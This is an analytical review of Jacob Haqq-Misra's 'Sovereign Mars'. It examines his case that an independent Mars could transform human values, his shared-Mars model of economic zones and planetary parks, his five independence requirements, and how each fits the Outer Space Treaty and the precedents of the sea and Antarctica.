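# Jacob Haqq-Misra's "Sovereign Mars" and the governance of space settlement

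## The book, its argument about values, and the law that applies on Mars

*Sovereign Mars* (2022), by Jacob Haqq-Misra, is a book about who should govern settlers on Mars. The main law that applies to the planet now is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a product of the Cold War. Haqq-Misra works out two answers. In one, Earth's nations share Mars, each using part of it within limits. In the other, Mars is sovereign before the first settlers arrive, and equal in law to the whole of Earth. Sovereignty here means supreme authority over a territory and the people in it. He takes the second answer seriously because he thinks an independent Mars could change what people on Earth care about, hence the book's subtitle, *Transforming Our Values through Space Settlement*.

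Haqq-Misra is an astrobiologist, a scientist who studies the possibility of life beyond Earth, at the Blue Marble Space Institute of Science in Seattle. NASA has funded his work on technosignatures, which are detectable signs of alien technology. In an interview for The College Fix's article *Astrobiologists concerned about imperialistic consequences of galactic exploration*, he said he had no definitive answers about Mars but wanted people to keep discussing the questions "before we're standing on Mars". He prefers the word "settlement" to "colony" because "colony" implies that the place still belongs to a homeland.

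### From contest essay to book

The idea began as an entry in a 2014 essay contest on the question "How Should Humanity Steer the Future?" The Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), which mostly supports research in physics and cosmology, organised the contest. Its contests are open to professionals and the public. Haqq-Misra's essay, *The Transformative Value of Liberating Mars* (2014), proposed to "liberate" the planet from Earth's control in advance. The journal *New Space* published it in 2016.

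Two further papers took up matters the essay had covered only briefly. Bruhns and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Sovereignty on Mars*, worked out a more conventional scheme under which Earth's nations and companies could make limited claims. *Can Deep Altruism Sustain Space Settlement?* (2018) dealt with the motives of people who would pay for a settlement and get nothing back. The book came out in November 2022 but has a 2023 imprint date, so citations differ on the year.

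*Sovereign Mars* has ten chapters. The first is about why anyone should live in space, and the second is about the history of sovereignty on Earth. Chapters three to five cover the Outer Space Treaty, the law of the sea and the Antarctic treaties, which Haqq-Misra uses in chapter six to build the shared-Mars model. Chapter seven is about transformative value, chapter eight about an independent Mars, and chapter nine about "deep altruism", his term for selfless work to produce knowledge that benefits people in the distant future. The last chapter, "Think Like a Martian", covers the physical and political limits on any scheme.

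Haqq-Misra gives three reasons for living in space: exploration, protection against catastrophes on Earth, and transformative value, which is the worth of an experience that changes a person's or a society's basic preferences. The case for independence depends on the third. A national base is enough for exploration, and a refuge has to be self-sufficient but has no obvious need to be a separate state.

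In 2014 Haqq-Misra could point to Mars One, a venture that promised a permanent colony by 2023 and went bankrupt in 2019. At the end of 2026 government plans centre on the Moon. NASA wants a permanent human presence there by 2032, according to ABC News' *NASA says it's 'making a lot of progress' on moon base plans* (2026), but has set no year for landing people on Mars, according to ECONEWS's *NASA still has no year for the first human Mars landing* (2026). SpaceX has also put a lunar city first. Its founder, Elon Musk, hopes to land an uncrewed Starship rocket on Mars in five or six years, according to Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026). Starship reached orbit for the first time only in September, on a flight that SpaceX cut short, according to AP's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026).

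### Why Mars should change anyone's values

The fullest open statement of the argument is the 2014 essay, and Haqq-Misra's later summaries of the book keep its core. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Humanity already has the technical knowledge to solve its largest problems. For climate change, that means cleaner energy, adaptation and, if necessary, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate).
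2. The problems persist because people lack the moral insight to apply that knowledge, and current political, religious, economic and philosophical debate is unlikely to supply it.
3. Transformative experiences can supply moral insight, because they lead people to examine and revise their preferences.
4. A second civilization, developing independently of Earth, would be such an experience for humanity as a whole.
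5. A Mars that Earth's nations and companies run as an extension of themselves would not.

Haqq-Misra concludes that Mars should be free of Earth's control before anyone lands. Critics might prefer that Earth support the first colonies and free them once they succeed, but he replies that this would be too late, because Earth's interests would be very hard to remove once established. The book turns his conclusion into five requirements, under which settlers give up their citizenship on Earth and the two planets do not trade.

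The third premise draws on two philosophers. Bryan Norton, in *Why Preserve Natural Variety?* (1987), wanted a reason to protect wild species beyond their usefulness. Economists usually measure a thing's value by how well it satisfies preferences people already have. Norton added that a thing can be valuable because encountering it leads people to change their preferences. One of Haqq-Misra's examples is a rich young man with a trust fund, whose friends take him on a canoe trip. He finds more joy in nature than in anything he owns. Before the trip he might have paid very little for it, and that price would not have reflected what the trip was worth to him.

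L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people things they could not learn any other way and also change what they want. Paul's best-known example is becoming a parent. People deciding whether to have a child cannot work out in advance how good the result will be, because they would need knowledge and preferences that they can gain only by becoming parents. Haqq-Misra takes from Paul the idea that certain changes of mind are impossible without the experience that causes them, and he applies it to whole societies. His examples of past transformations include the Agricultural and Copernican revolutions and the photographs of Earth from Apollo 17 and Voyager 1, which he credits with encouraging environmentalism.

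### Would the change be a good one?

Paul's difficulty also applies to Mars. If nobody can foresee how an independent Mars would alter human values, nobody can promise that it would improve them. The canoe trip and Haqq-Misra's other example, a concert violinist who turns to jazz because of an improvised rock concert, both end happily. But joining a cult or fighting in a war can also remake a person's preferences.

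Haqq-Misra asks how to tell beneficial sources of transformation from harmful ones and admits that the question is hard. He tentatively suggests avoiding experiences that indoctrinate people or restrict their preferences, and seeking ones that challenge the boundary between self and environment. He writes of Mars itself, "I cannot predict the outcome of this experiment". A decade later, in *Sovereignty on Mars* (2025), which summarises the book, he still expected settlement to drive innovation in ways that "cannot be easily anticipated".

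His first rule may even count against Mars. A small settlement that depends on machinery for its air leaves little room for dissent. In *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars*, Ferguson and Haqq-Misra (2026) report one scholar's argument that the first permanent settlements will almost inevitably be authoritarian in practice, because survival will depend on unity of command. Other scholars they cite think democracy or rule by technical experts is more likely.

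In Haqq-Misra's favour, Earth would be free to ignore whatever Mars came up with. People on Earth could look at a Martian institution, decide whether they liked it, and copy the parts that worked. That is a decent reason to want more experiments in government, but it differs from his, because people would be judging Mars by the values they already hold, and those values would not be transformed.

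The young man had to get into the canoe to have his experience, whereas nearly everyone on Earth would know the Martian civilization only from reports. The photographs are Haqq-Misra's best evidence that reports can be enough, since fewer than thirty people have ever travelled to the Moon. But the Apollo photograph came out of a national programme, and Haqq-Misra himself describes the space race as a nuclear arms race in disguise. So on his own account, a project that a government ran for reasons of rivalry still changed how people saw the world, which counts against premise 5. He also expects the first human step on Mars to have "incalculable transformative value", and he sets no condition on who sends the person who takes it. Premise 5 is therefore too strong. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that a Mars under Earth's control would teach people little that is new about how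 to organise a civilization.

### Can one more civilization be an experiment?

Even the narrower version needs Mars to work as a "test bed" and a point of comparison, in the words of the 2014 essay. A controlled experiment changes one thing and holds the rest constant. On Mars almost everything would change at once. Settlers would live in different gravity and breathe manufactured air, and they would all be people who volunteered to leave Earth. If they shared wealth more evenly than people on Earth, nobody could tell whether the cause was their constitution or their living conditions.

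The settlers would bring languages, schooling and ideas about property with them. Haqq-Misra hopes they will draw on human history to avoid repeating its mistakes. This is sensible advice, but following it would make their civilization less independent of Earth's.

Haqq-Misra's answer is to limit contact with Earth after the founding. In *A Model for Economic Freedom on Mars* (2024), he describes the independence rules as an artificial separation meant to let Mars diverge from Earth as far as possible, and he accepts that the two economies might rejoin much later. The separation would keep out new influence from Earth, but not the influence the founders brought with them. He also says that a sovereign Mars need not have a single government. Having several governments would help more than the separation, because observers could compare settlements that face the same cold and dependence on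 machines but live under different laws.

History also offers something close to a second instance, since cities and states arose in the Americas without help from Eurasia. Scholars have learned much from comparing the two, but it is hard to argue that the comparison gave humanity the moral insight to deal with its common problems.

### Is moral insight what is missing?

The second premise looks like the weakest. Haqq-Misra takes the phrase "extension in morality" from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, whose 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* describes herders ruining a shared pasture. Each herder gets the whole gain from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage, so each keeps adding animals. Even a herder who understands the damage and cares about it loses by holding back alone. Hardin concluded that appeals to conscience would fail and that people would have to agree on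 enforceable rules. The 2014 essay nevertheless cites him in support of voluntary limits on having children.

Haqq-Misra's later work also emphasizes incentives over moral insight. In the 2024 paper, he discusses a banking reform that American economists proposed during the Great Depression, and he expects people who would lose their source of wealth to resist any attempt at it on Earth. Ferguson and Haqq-Misra go further and assume that settlers will act mainly from self-interest and competition. They still expect rivals on Mars to agree on technical standards, such as those for distress signals and for fittings that connect one settlement's life support to another's, because a mismatch could kill everybody in a settlement. These incentives would work even if the settlers' values had not changed.

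The two kinds of explanation are partly compatible. Voters who cared about different things might tolerate less from vested interests, and if the reform succeeded on Mars, its opponents could no longer use the excuse that nobody had tried it. But the people who block it on Earth today would still have as much money at stake as before.

Other writers have criticized the general hope that space will improve society. Scientific American's *Why Settling Mars Is a Terrible Idea*, a review of Kelly and Zach Weinersmith's book *A City on Mars*, questions the idea that people can reinvent their society by leaving Earth. The Space Review's *Lunacy* discusses a 2026 book of the same name, in which Ben Bramble attacks ten "false promises" of the new space age. The article lists a million-person city on Mars and metals from asteroids among the visions that have so far failed to come true. Haqq-Misra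 promises less than that. He writes that even if nobody ever settles Mars, working out how to govern it is useful for imagining other ways to govern Earth, which a reader can accept while rejecting all five of his premises.

### The Outer Space Treaty and the Moon Agreement

Even a settlement meant to be independent would begin under existing law, which ties people on Mars to states on Earth. The Outer Space Treaty has 115 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, according to *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2024).

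Article II contains the non-appropriation principle, which bars nations from claiming a celestial body as their territory. The ban extends to claims "by means of use or occupation", so a state can arrive first, stay for decades and build a town without gaining title to the ground. When the US Congress authorised the Apollo astronauts to plant a flag on the Moon, it described the flag as a symbol of national celebration, not a territorial claim.

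Haqq-Misra has read Article II of the Outer Space Treaty in more than one way. In a magazine piece, *The new frontier* (2015), he took the treaty to forbid nations from colonizing space at all, with the odd result that private groups might have more permanent access to Mars than governments. Bruhns and Haqq-Misra called the article's application to peaceful settlement unclear. By 2024 he read it more narrowly, as allowing a state to land, build and stay but not to acquire sovereignty by doing so. This reading fits the text better, because Article II prohibits appropriation and mentions use and occupation only as ways a state might attempt it. How the article applies to mining is less clear. The United States, Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have authorised companies to extract resources in space, on the view that this does not appropriate territory.

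Article I opens space to every state "on a basis of equality" and makes its exploration and use the "province of all mankind". Those words apply to these activities and do not make Mars common property. Haqq-Misra notes that legal scholars generally do not read them as requiring spacefaring countries to hand over technology or wealth.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 was an attempt to create such a duty. It covers the Moon, Mars and the other bodies of the solar system, and declares them and their resources the "common heritage of mankind", with a new international regime to share out the benefits. It has been in force since 1984 but binds only the states that joined. Haqq-Misra counts seventeen, none of them able to launch its own spacecraft, and most scholars consider the treaty a failure.

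The Outer Space Treaty also covers private settlers. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise their activities and keep them under "continuing supervision". The United States would therefore be responsible for a SpaceX town on Mars. It is unclear how any government would supervise a town that is months away by rocket.

### Owning the building and not the ground

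Article VIII gives states the legal means to govern people in space. The state that registered a launched object keeps jurisdiction over it "and over any personnel thereof". Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over particular people or objects, and a state can hold it in space without owning territory there. Launching an object into space, or landing or building it on another world, does not change who owns it.

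Suppose an American company lands a habitat on a Martian plain, and the United States has entered it in its register of space objects. The company still owns the habitat and its equipment, and American law applies if one crew member robs another inside. Nobody owns the ground underneath. A Chinese crew may set up nearby, and the United States cannot object that the land is American. Under Article XII, Chinese representatives may visit the habitat if they give reasonable notice and China opens its own stations in return. If the company later removes the habitat, the United States has no claim to the site.

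The International Space Station already works this way. Haqq-Misra describes it as modules with five national owners, each module under its owner's law. The partners need extensive agreements to manage shared equipment and data.

These rules suit a base better than a society. The term "personnel" fits a crew on contract but fits the crew's grandchildren poorly. They would be born on Mars, in houses of Martian brick that no state launched or registered. The longer a settlement lasts, the more of its people will be born there and the more of its buildings will be made from local materials.

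## Mars shared by Earth's nations: limited claims and protected parks

Nobody disputes who owns a habitat on Mars, but settlers also need ice for water, oxygen and fuel, and the ice is in ground that no state may own. The book's more conventional proposal would give each settlement an exclusive right to the resources around it but no title to the land. Haqq-Misra bases it on how countries already share the oceans and Antarctica. He calls such arrangements cooperative sovereignty, meaning that states share the use of a region without giving up their own authority. Bruhns and Haqq-Misra set out the details in a 2016 paper in *Space Policy*, and Haqq-Misra's later articles summarise what he added in the book.

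### The Law of the Sea

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, in force since 1994, divides the water off a country's coast into bands. The first 12 nautical miles (22 km) are the country's territory. Foreign ships may pass through but may not fish, do research or hold military exercises there. The exclusive economic zone extends to 200 nautical miles (370 km) from the coast. Only that country may fish, mine or build installations in this zone, but foreign ships may cross it freely. The high seas lie beyond it and are open to everyone.

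The exclusive economic zone matters most for Mars because it separates the right to use resources from ownership of the territory. Even the United States, which has never ratified the convention, accepts the zones as customary law, or law based on what states consistently do. Haqq-Misra admits that countries abuse the system. France and the United States have the largest zones because they hold many small islands, and China routinely violates the zone of the Philippines.

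The United States objected to the rules for minerals on the deep seabed, outside any country's zone. The convention declares these minerals the "common heritage of mankind" and puts the International Seabed Authority in charge of them. Under the original plan, the Authority would have run its own mining enterprise, at least as large as any competitor, and given developing countries its profits and the fees paid by other miners. Industrial countries negotiated changes to the convention that favoured the free market, but the United States still did not ratify it.

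Haqq-Misra lists Israel, Turkey and Venezuela as other countries that stayed out for the same reason. That reason is doubtful for Turkey, whose best-known objection is to the 12-mile limit in the Aegean, where Greek islands lie close to its coast. The evidence that states reject compulsory sharing therefore depends more on the United States than his list suggests.

Plastic pollution is another problem on the high seas. Much of it has collected in the Great Pacific Garbage Patch, and estimates of the patch's size range from that of Texas to that of the continental United States. The convention doesn't give any country sufficient reason to clean it up. Bruhns and Haqq-Misra conclude that any scheme for Mars needs a way to deal with damage to places that nobody controls.

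### Antarctica and the whaling case

By the 1950s seven countries, including Britain, Argentina and Australia, had claimed parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlapped. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 set these claims aside without confirming or cancelling them, barred new claims and military activity, and committed its members to sharing scientific results. A later protocol bans mining except for research. The ban has no expiry date, but from 2048 three quarters of the voting members could overturn it. Bruhns and Haqq-Misra think the members have cooperated so well partly because there has been little money to make in Antarctica.

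The members also refused to create a strong central body. Argentina, Chile, Australia and France would accept a secretariat only if it was limited to minor administration.

A dispute over whaling showed that the treaty had not settled territorial claims. A Japanese company, Kyodo Senpaku Kaisha, was hunting minke whales off the part of Antarctica that Australia claims, under a Japanese licence for scientific research. Australia had declared the same waters a sanctuary and banned people of any nationality from killing whales there. In 2004 Humane Society International, an animal welfare charity, asked an Australian court to stop the company. The court at first declined because it could not enforce a ruling and the case might cause a conflict with Japan. It later took the case, and in 2008 it ruled that the company had broken Australian law. Japan does not recognise Australia's claim, and nobody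 enforced the ruling.

Bruhns and Haqq-Misra take *Humane Society International v Kyodo* as a warning that vagueness about ownership works only until somebody tests it. Mars would therefore need an agreed procedure for disputes. Haqq-Misra's 2025 article describes the case as an attempt by Australia to exert sovereignty, but a charity sued, which shows that a private group can take a question to court even when governments have agreed to leave it alone.

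The International Court of Justice issued a more effective judgment on the whaling in 2014, ordering Japan to halt its Antarctic programme because the court found that it lacked scientific merit. Australia had brought the case under a whaling treaty that both countries had joined, so the judges did not have to decide who owned the water. Japan had also accepted the international court's authority beforehand, which it had never done with the Australian court.

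### Three constraints

Bruhns and Haqq-Misra drew five conditions from these precedents. A workable scheme for Mars could have no strong central authority, no compulsory sharing of wealth and no ban on commerce, and it would need procedures both for disputes and for damage to shared areas. In the book, Haqq-Misra kept the first two conditions and added a prediction about treaties. He calls the result the pragmatic constraints, and Haqq-Misra quotes them from the book in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*. In plainer words:

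1. Some or all of the major spacefaring states will oppose any new international organisation with jurisdiction over activities in space.
2. No rule that makes states share space resources will win over every spacefaring state.
3. No new space treaty will attract enough spacefaring states to matter as international law.

Haqq-Misra supports the first constraint with the Seabed Authority and the weak Antarctic secretariat, the second with the seabed dispute and the Moon Agreement, and the third with the Moon Agreement again and the absence of any significant UN space treaty since. That is not much history for forecasting the politics of Mars, and he calls the constraints a working hypothesis that future events could prove false.

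The constraints are also weaker than they sound. In 2025 Haqq-Misra shortened them to "no world space agency", "no redistribution" and "no new space treaties", but in the book's wording a single opponent is enough to confirm the first, and a single absentee confirms the second. The Law of the Sea has both opponents and absentees, yet most countries belong to it and the Seabed Authority exists. The first two constraints therefore rule out only unanimity, and leave room for an organisation that most spacefaring states join. It would still be of little use if the country sending most of the settlers stayed out.

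### How settlements would share the planet

A planetary park is a region of Mars closed to settlement and protected for its scientific value, history or beauty. Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck, who proposed the idea in 2004, suggested seven, including a polar park, the volcano Olympus Mons, the Hellas basin and the sites of old rovers. Visitors would keep to set routes, sterilise the outside of their suits and leave no waste or spacecraft parts behind. In Bruhns and Haqq-Misra's model, an international group of scientists, experts and leaders would choose the sites by consensus before anyone lands. Their example of such a process is the survey of scientists that helps NASA choose its missions each decade.

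A party that lands outside the parks may claim an exclusive economic zone. Bruhns and Haqq-Misra suggest a radius of perhaps 100 km and would prefer to fix the figure before settlement begins. Only the settlement at the centre may use the resources in its zone. Other people may cross the zone, land in it or live there, so newcomers could stay near an established settlement while they look for a site of their own. A settlement that needs a larger zone must get the other settlements to agree.

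The owner's national law applies to both residents and visitors inside each station, as on the International Space Station. Outside, settlers remain under their own country's law, so a Chinese visitor who assaults someone outside an American station is subject to Chinese law.

A Mars Secretariat would keep legal documents, help settlements communicate and mediate between them. It would have no power over the settlements, and only they would fund or staff it, so that institutions on Earth could not use it to gain influence. Only the settlements already on Mars would have the right to make and amend common rules.

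When diplomacy fails to settle a dispute, a temporary tribunal decides it. Its members come from settlements that aren't involved in the dispute, and the country or company behind each settlement nominates them. If every settlement is involved, countries that are still trying to reach Mars could supply the members. Bruhns and Haqq-Misra want to keep such disputes away from the courts of Earth. They cite the American Revolution as an example of what happens when distant rulers and colonists develop different interests.

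But the tribunal may not solve the problem the whaling case exposed. Suppose a Chinese crew camps 40 km from an American station and drills for ice. The ice is in the American zone, but China has never recognised the zone, and Chinese law permits the drilling. A tribunal could rule for the Americans, and China could ignore it as Japan ignored the Australian court. The ruling would be effective only if China had accepted the tribunal's authority in advance. With few settlements, neutral tribunal members would also be hard to find, since most of the candidates might come from the same country as one of the parties.

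The proposals for shared areas are even less detailed. Settlements must keep their own zones reasonably clear of debris, and the Secretariat would help people talk to one another to reduce other problems. This leaves the land between zones in much the same position as the high seas.

### A zone the size of Belgium

A circular zone with a radius of 100 km covers about 31,400 square kilometres, slightly more than Belgium. That is roughly 0.02% of the surface of Mars, which is about 144 million square kilometres. With no land set aside for parks, the total area of Mars equals that of about 4,600 zones, but only about 4,200 would fit without overlapping because circles leave gaps between them.

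Sites vary more than the average suggests. Settlers want ice near the surface, plenty of sunlight, and flat ground at low elevation, where there is more air to slow a spacecraft down. If one site in twenty were good enough, there would be room for about 210 zones, still far more than anyone is likely to need this century. Early arrivals would therefore not shut everyone else out, but they could take the few best places, and the model does not compensate latecomers for that.

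A fixed radius also fits badly with the authors' principle that settlers should claim only as much land as they can reasonably use. They compare this principle to the philosopher John Locke's view that the value of land depends on the labour people put into it. Locke added that enough land, and as good, should remain for others. A fixed radius could give a crew of twelve an area the size of Belgium, which they could not work. A government could also reserve each promising ice field for decades by putting a small station on it, much as France and the United States control large areas of ocean through small islands.

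Bruhns and Haqq-Misra foresee part of this problem and propose limits on the share of Mars that any one party, and humanity as a whole, may claim. But they would set the limits only after settlement is under way. By then the settlements would have the sole right to amend the rules, so the settlements would be voting on how much they could take. Bruhns and Haqq-Misra warn elsewhere that companies' claims will be much harder to change if nobody has set guidelines beforehand, which is a good reason to fix the limits along with the radius.

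### Is an exclusive zone a territorial claim?

The authors say their model fits the Outer Space Treaty because a settlement governs only its own station and cannot keep other people out of its zone. But Article II prohibits national appropriation "by any other means" as well as by claims of sovereignty, and an exclusive right to take the ice would give a mining company most of what owning the land would.

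Two comparisons weaken the case for economic zones on Mars. National space-mining laws, such as the American one, let a company own what it has extracted, which is a smaller claim than reserving everything still in the ground. At sea, a country has an economic zone because it owns the coast, but nobody can own the point on Mars from which a zone would be measured. A zone 200 km across looks like appropriation. A small area around a working mine would be easier to justify, since other crews could not safely drill there anyway.

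Parks also face a legal problem, because Article I of the Outer Space Treaty guarantees free access to celestial bodies. A group of countries therefore cannot close part of Mars to a country that disagrees.

Bruhns and Haqq-Misra recommended rewording Article II of the treaty to bar appropriation "by means of use or occupation to the exclusion of other nations". They meant this to permit mining and economic zones. But a zone in which only one settlement may take the resources is a use that excludes other nations, so the new wording could be read as banning the model they meant to protect. They also mentioned deleting the words about use and occupation, but said this would be dangerous because it would open space to something like historical colonialism.

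Haqq-Misra's later work makes any amendment look unlikely. An amendment to the Outer Space Treaty binds only the states that accept it, so it faces the same difficulty as a new treaty, and according to the third constraint, new treaties will fail. In 2025 he suggested that economic zones could instead arise from common practice or local agreements, as they did at sea. Chile and Peru claimed 200-mile zones in 1947, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea recognised such zones 35 years later.

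This removes most of the contradiction but creates problems for the model. If practice makes the law, the first settlements will decide the radius of a zone, so it will not be fixed in advance. Custom also cannot create the parks before people arrive, because until then there is no practice on Mars. So creating the parks, which is supposed to come first, is the step that most needs an agreement between governments.

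### Could governments agree on parks?

Some scientists think the agreement is already urgent. Clare Fletcher and colleagues want legal or other norms to protect important sites before missions damage them, according to Universe Today's *We Need to Consider Conservation Efforts on Mars*. Fletcher's university in Sydney, UNSW (2024), reported that a 2023 test launch of SpaceX's Starship threw concrete and debris across an area one kilometre in diameter. That is 156 times the area of Home Plate, a small plateau on Mars that a NASA rover explored. A launch from Earth needs far more thrust than a landing on Mars, so the comparison probably overstates the danger, but a park would still need a wide margin around it.

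Profitiliotis and Haqq-Misra (2023), in *The Future of Space Activities and Preservation on Mars*, used a policy Delphi to ask experts what they thought was possible. In this type of survey, anonymous participants answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's arguments in between. It is meant to bring out disagreements, though the researchers counted 75% support as consensus. Seventeen experts completed the first round in 2021, and 13 completed the third and final round.

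Twelve of the 13 thought governments could feasibly agree on how to conduct activities on Mars within a preservation framework. Ten thought national laws on the subject were feasible, but only seven thought a new UN agency to run the framework was. The sceptics argued that many countries would refuse to submit to the agency. Seven disagreed that activity on Mars would reduce conflict between countries, and three agreed.

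The doubts about an agency support the first constraint. The near-unanimous answer on agreement seems to contradict the third, but the question did not specify a treaty. The experts' examples of success included voluntary guidelines against contaminating other planets as well as the Antarctic Treaty. The panel was also poorly suited to forecasting diplomacy. All its members worked for organisations in the Western world, none represented a private space company, and only one reported expertise in space law.

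Some participants feared that a country could use a reserve as cover for taking territory, since whoever protects an area may end up controlling it. Another objection was that "preservation" suggests a ban on all use, and that governments would more readily accept "conservation", which allows some. A park system with several levels of protection might therefore win more support than one that closes large regions entirely.

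### The constraints and recent events

Since the book appeared, governments have mostly behaved as Haqq-Misra expected. Countries that avoid binding treaties are evidently willing to sign looser agreements. The Artemis Accords, a US-led set of non-binding principles for exploring space, gained their 77th signatory when Uzbekistan joined in October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). Turkey, which has stayed out of the Law of the Sea, signed in August (NASA, 2026).

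The Accords also let signatories announce "safety zones" around their operations, and others are expected to coordinate with them to avoid interference. These zones resemble the economic zone, but they are temporary and reserve no resources. China has not signed the Accords, so an arrangement developed from safety zones would lack the consent of one of the countries most likely to reach Mars.

The seabed dispute has become more serious since Bruhns and Haqq-Misra wrote. At that time, nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially, and some in the US government were calling for ratification. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has since applied under American law for a licence to explore and a permit to mine in international waters. It expects a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).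 Conservation groups have sued the US agency handling the application, saying it withheld documents from the public, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). If the agency grants the permit, the United States, which is outside the convention, will have authorised mining of what the convention's members call the common heritage of mankind.

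Economic zones are faring better. In November the United States awarded its first leases for deep-sea mining exploration in its own waters. Tomassoni (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* that a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, about the area of four proposed zones on Mars. Environmentalists have vowed to stop the deal, but the country's right to lease its own seabed is not in doubt. The contrast favours the decision to base the Mars model on zones and leave out compulsory sharing.

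The best evidence against the constraints also comes from the sea. In 2023 UN members adopted a treaty on biodiversity in the high seas, which came into force in January 2026. It sets out how to create protected areas in waters that no country owns, which is close to what planetary parks would need. It also requires members to share benefits from the genetic material of marine life. The United States has not joined, and the treaty does not apply to space, so the constraints still hold as Haqq-Misra worded them. But he based them partly on the failure of compulsory sharing at sea, and a new treaty that requires sharing there is a reason to be less confident in them.

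## A Mars independent of Earth: the five requirements and their critics

Under the shared model, every settlement would stay attached to a country or company on Earth. The book's other proposal, the sovereign Mars model, would end that attachment before anyone lands and make Mars an independent planetary state.

### The five requirements

Haqq-Misra lists five requirements on pages 189 and 190 of the book, and Haqq-Misra reprinted them in his 2024 paper on a Martian economy. In plainer words:

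1. People who move to Mars permanently become citizens of Mars and give up every citizenship they hold on Earth. They may not represent anyone's interests on Earth or acquire wealth there.
2. People on Earth may not acquire wealth on Mars, trade with it, or interfere in its politics, economy, culture or society.
3. Scientists from Earth may work on Mars only with Martian permission, for peaceful purposes, and with Martian scientists involved. The two planets may exchange research and information only for scientific or educational goals that they share.
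4. Only citizens of Mars decide how to use its land. Nobody from Earth may own, use or occupy any of it.
5. Anything that people bring from Earth is a gift and stays on Mars. Nobody on Earth may demand resources from Martians.

Each requirement blocks a different kind of influence from Earth. The first replaces settlers' national citizenship on Earth with planetary citizenship, or legal membership of Mars, because a settler with a passport and savings in Texas would have a reason to run the settlement for Texans. The trade ban keeps out investors who might want a say in return for their money. The science rule allows knowledge to be shared but stops governments from using research stations as footholds. The land rule prevents colonial claims. The gift rule prevents debts, because a lender could threaten to take back a habitat.

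In the 2014 essay, Haqq-Misra proposed a looser rule on science, which allowed exploration to continue as long as it did not interfere with the new civilization. He did not say who would judge that. In the book, the Martians decide, so NASA would have to ask them before landing a probe. The book also adds the word "gifts" to the rule on equipment. Read literally, that rule covers the NASA rovers already on Mars.

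### First SpaceX, then China

Haqq-Misra illustrates the scheme with a SpaceX crew that founds the first settlement. The crew members become Martians and cut their political and economic ties with Earth. Their equipment belongs to Mars, and SpaceX can no longer tell them what to do. The company may send more supplies, but only as gifts, because trade is forbidden. The crew may use the planet as it likes until a crew from China arrives. The two crews then decide how to divide land and resources, and neither SpaceX nor the Chinese government has any say.

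Suppose both crews want the same ice field. Under the shared model, a tribunal from other settlements would hear the case. Here there are no other settlements and no courts, so the crew already on the ice has the advantage until the settlers develop laws and ways of resolving conflicts, which Haqq-Misra expects them to do as more people arrive.

The first dozen settlers would also control the whole planet, whereas under the shared model they would control a zone the size of Belgium. It is unclear whether they could turn newcomers away. If so, they might keep Mars for themselves. Otherwise, a government on Earth could send several hundred people loyal to it, who would become Martians on paper and outvote everyone else.

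### Would existing law allow it?

Haqq-Misra says that the requirements could in principle fit within existing international law, though he expects many practical difficulties. This is partly right, since the Outer Space Treaty already bars nations from owning Martian land and does not stop owners from giving away their equipment, so SpaceX could sign its habitat over to the crew.

SpaceX could not give away jurisdiction over a Mars habitat, because it belongs to the state that registered the habitat. In Popular Science's *Should Mars Be Independent, Or Just A Colony Of Earth?*, the space law professor Frans von der Dunk compares settlers to sailors, who are under the law of their ship's flag state even in international waters. He thinks American settlers would probably remain under American jurisdiction and could not end their citizenship just by announcing it.

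Even if the United States let its settlers give up their citizenship, those in an American-registered habitat would still be under American law, because jurisdiction over a habitat's personnel does not depend on their nationality. To make them independent, the United States would also have to give up its jurisdiction over the habitat.

It would have good reasons to refuse. Under Article VII, a country that launches an object is liable for damage it does to other countries or their citizens, including on other worlds. If a donated reactor launched by the United States injured a visiting Chinese scientist, China could seek compensation from the United States. Article VI also requires "continuing supervision" of private activities, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on interfering in the settlement. A government might argue that the activities stopped being American once the people and equipment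 became Martian. No state has tested that argument, and accepting it would mean that no party to the treaty was responsible for some people in space.

Zhu and Haqq-Misra (2025) later conclude in *Can a Referendum Solve Problems of Shared Sovereignty on Mars?* that the host nation, meaning the country on Earth responsible for a settlement, will keep jurisdiction over the settlement's infrastructure.

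The stricter science rule conflicts further with the Outer Space Treaty, because Article I protects freedom of scientific investigation as well as free access. A country that had not accepted Martian independence could therefore land a probe on Mars without asking permission.

Making Mars sovereign before anyone arrives also raises a legal problem. The usual legal test of a state, from the Montevideo Convention of 1933, requires a permanent population and a government, and an empty planet has neither. Governments could at most promise to recognise a Martian state later. Parkita (2025), in *Tomorrow for which we are not prepared*, considers making settlers "citizens of Mars" under a separate body of law, but would put the institutions that run it under the authority of the United Nations. The settlers would then exchange a national government for the kind of world agency that Haqq-Misra expects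 spacefaring states to oppose.

The model is therefore compatible with existing law only if the states responsible for the settlers release them and other states agree not to use their right of access.

### Starlink's "free planet"

In 2020 SpaceX made its own declaration of Martian independence in the terms of service for test users of Starlink, its satellite internet service. For services provided on Mars or on the way there, customers had to recognise Mars as a "free planet" over which no government on Earth has authority. Settlers would resolve disputes through "self-governing principles" that they would establish when they arrived. For services on Earth and the Moon, the terms applied California law.

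Space lawyer Antonino Salmeri argues in *No, Mars is not a free planet, no matter what SpaceX says* that the clause has no legal force. He points out that a contract between a company and its customers cannot cancel the treaty obligations of the United States, which include jurisdiction under Article VIII and supervision under Article VI. The treaty also does not distinguish between the Moon and Mars. He adds that a company with such terms would not get permission to launch its ships to Mars.

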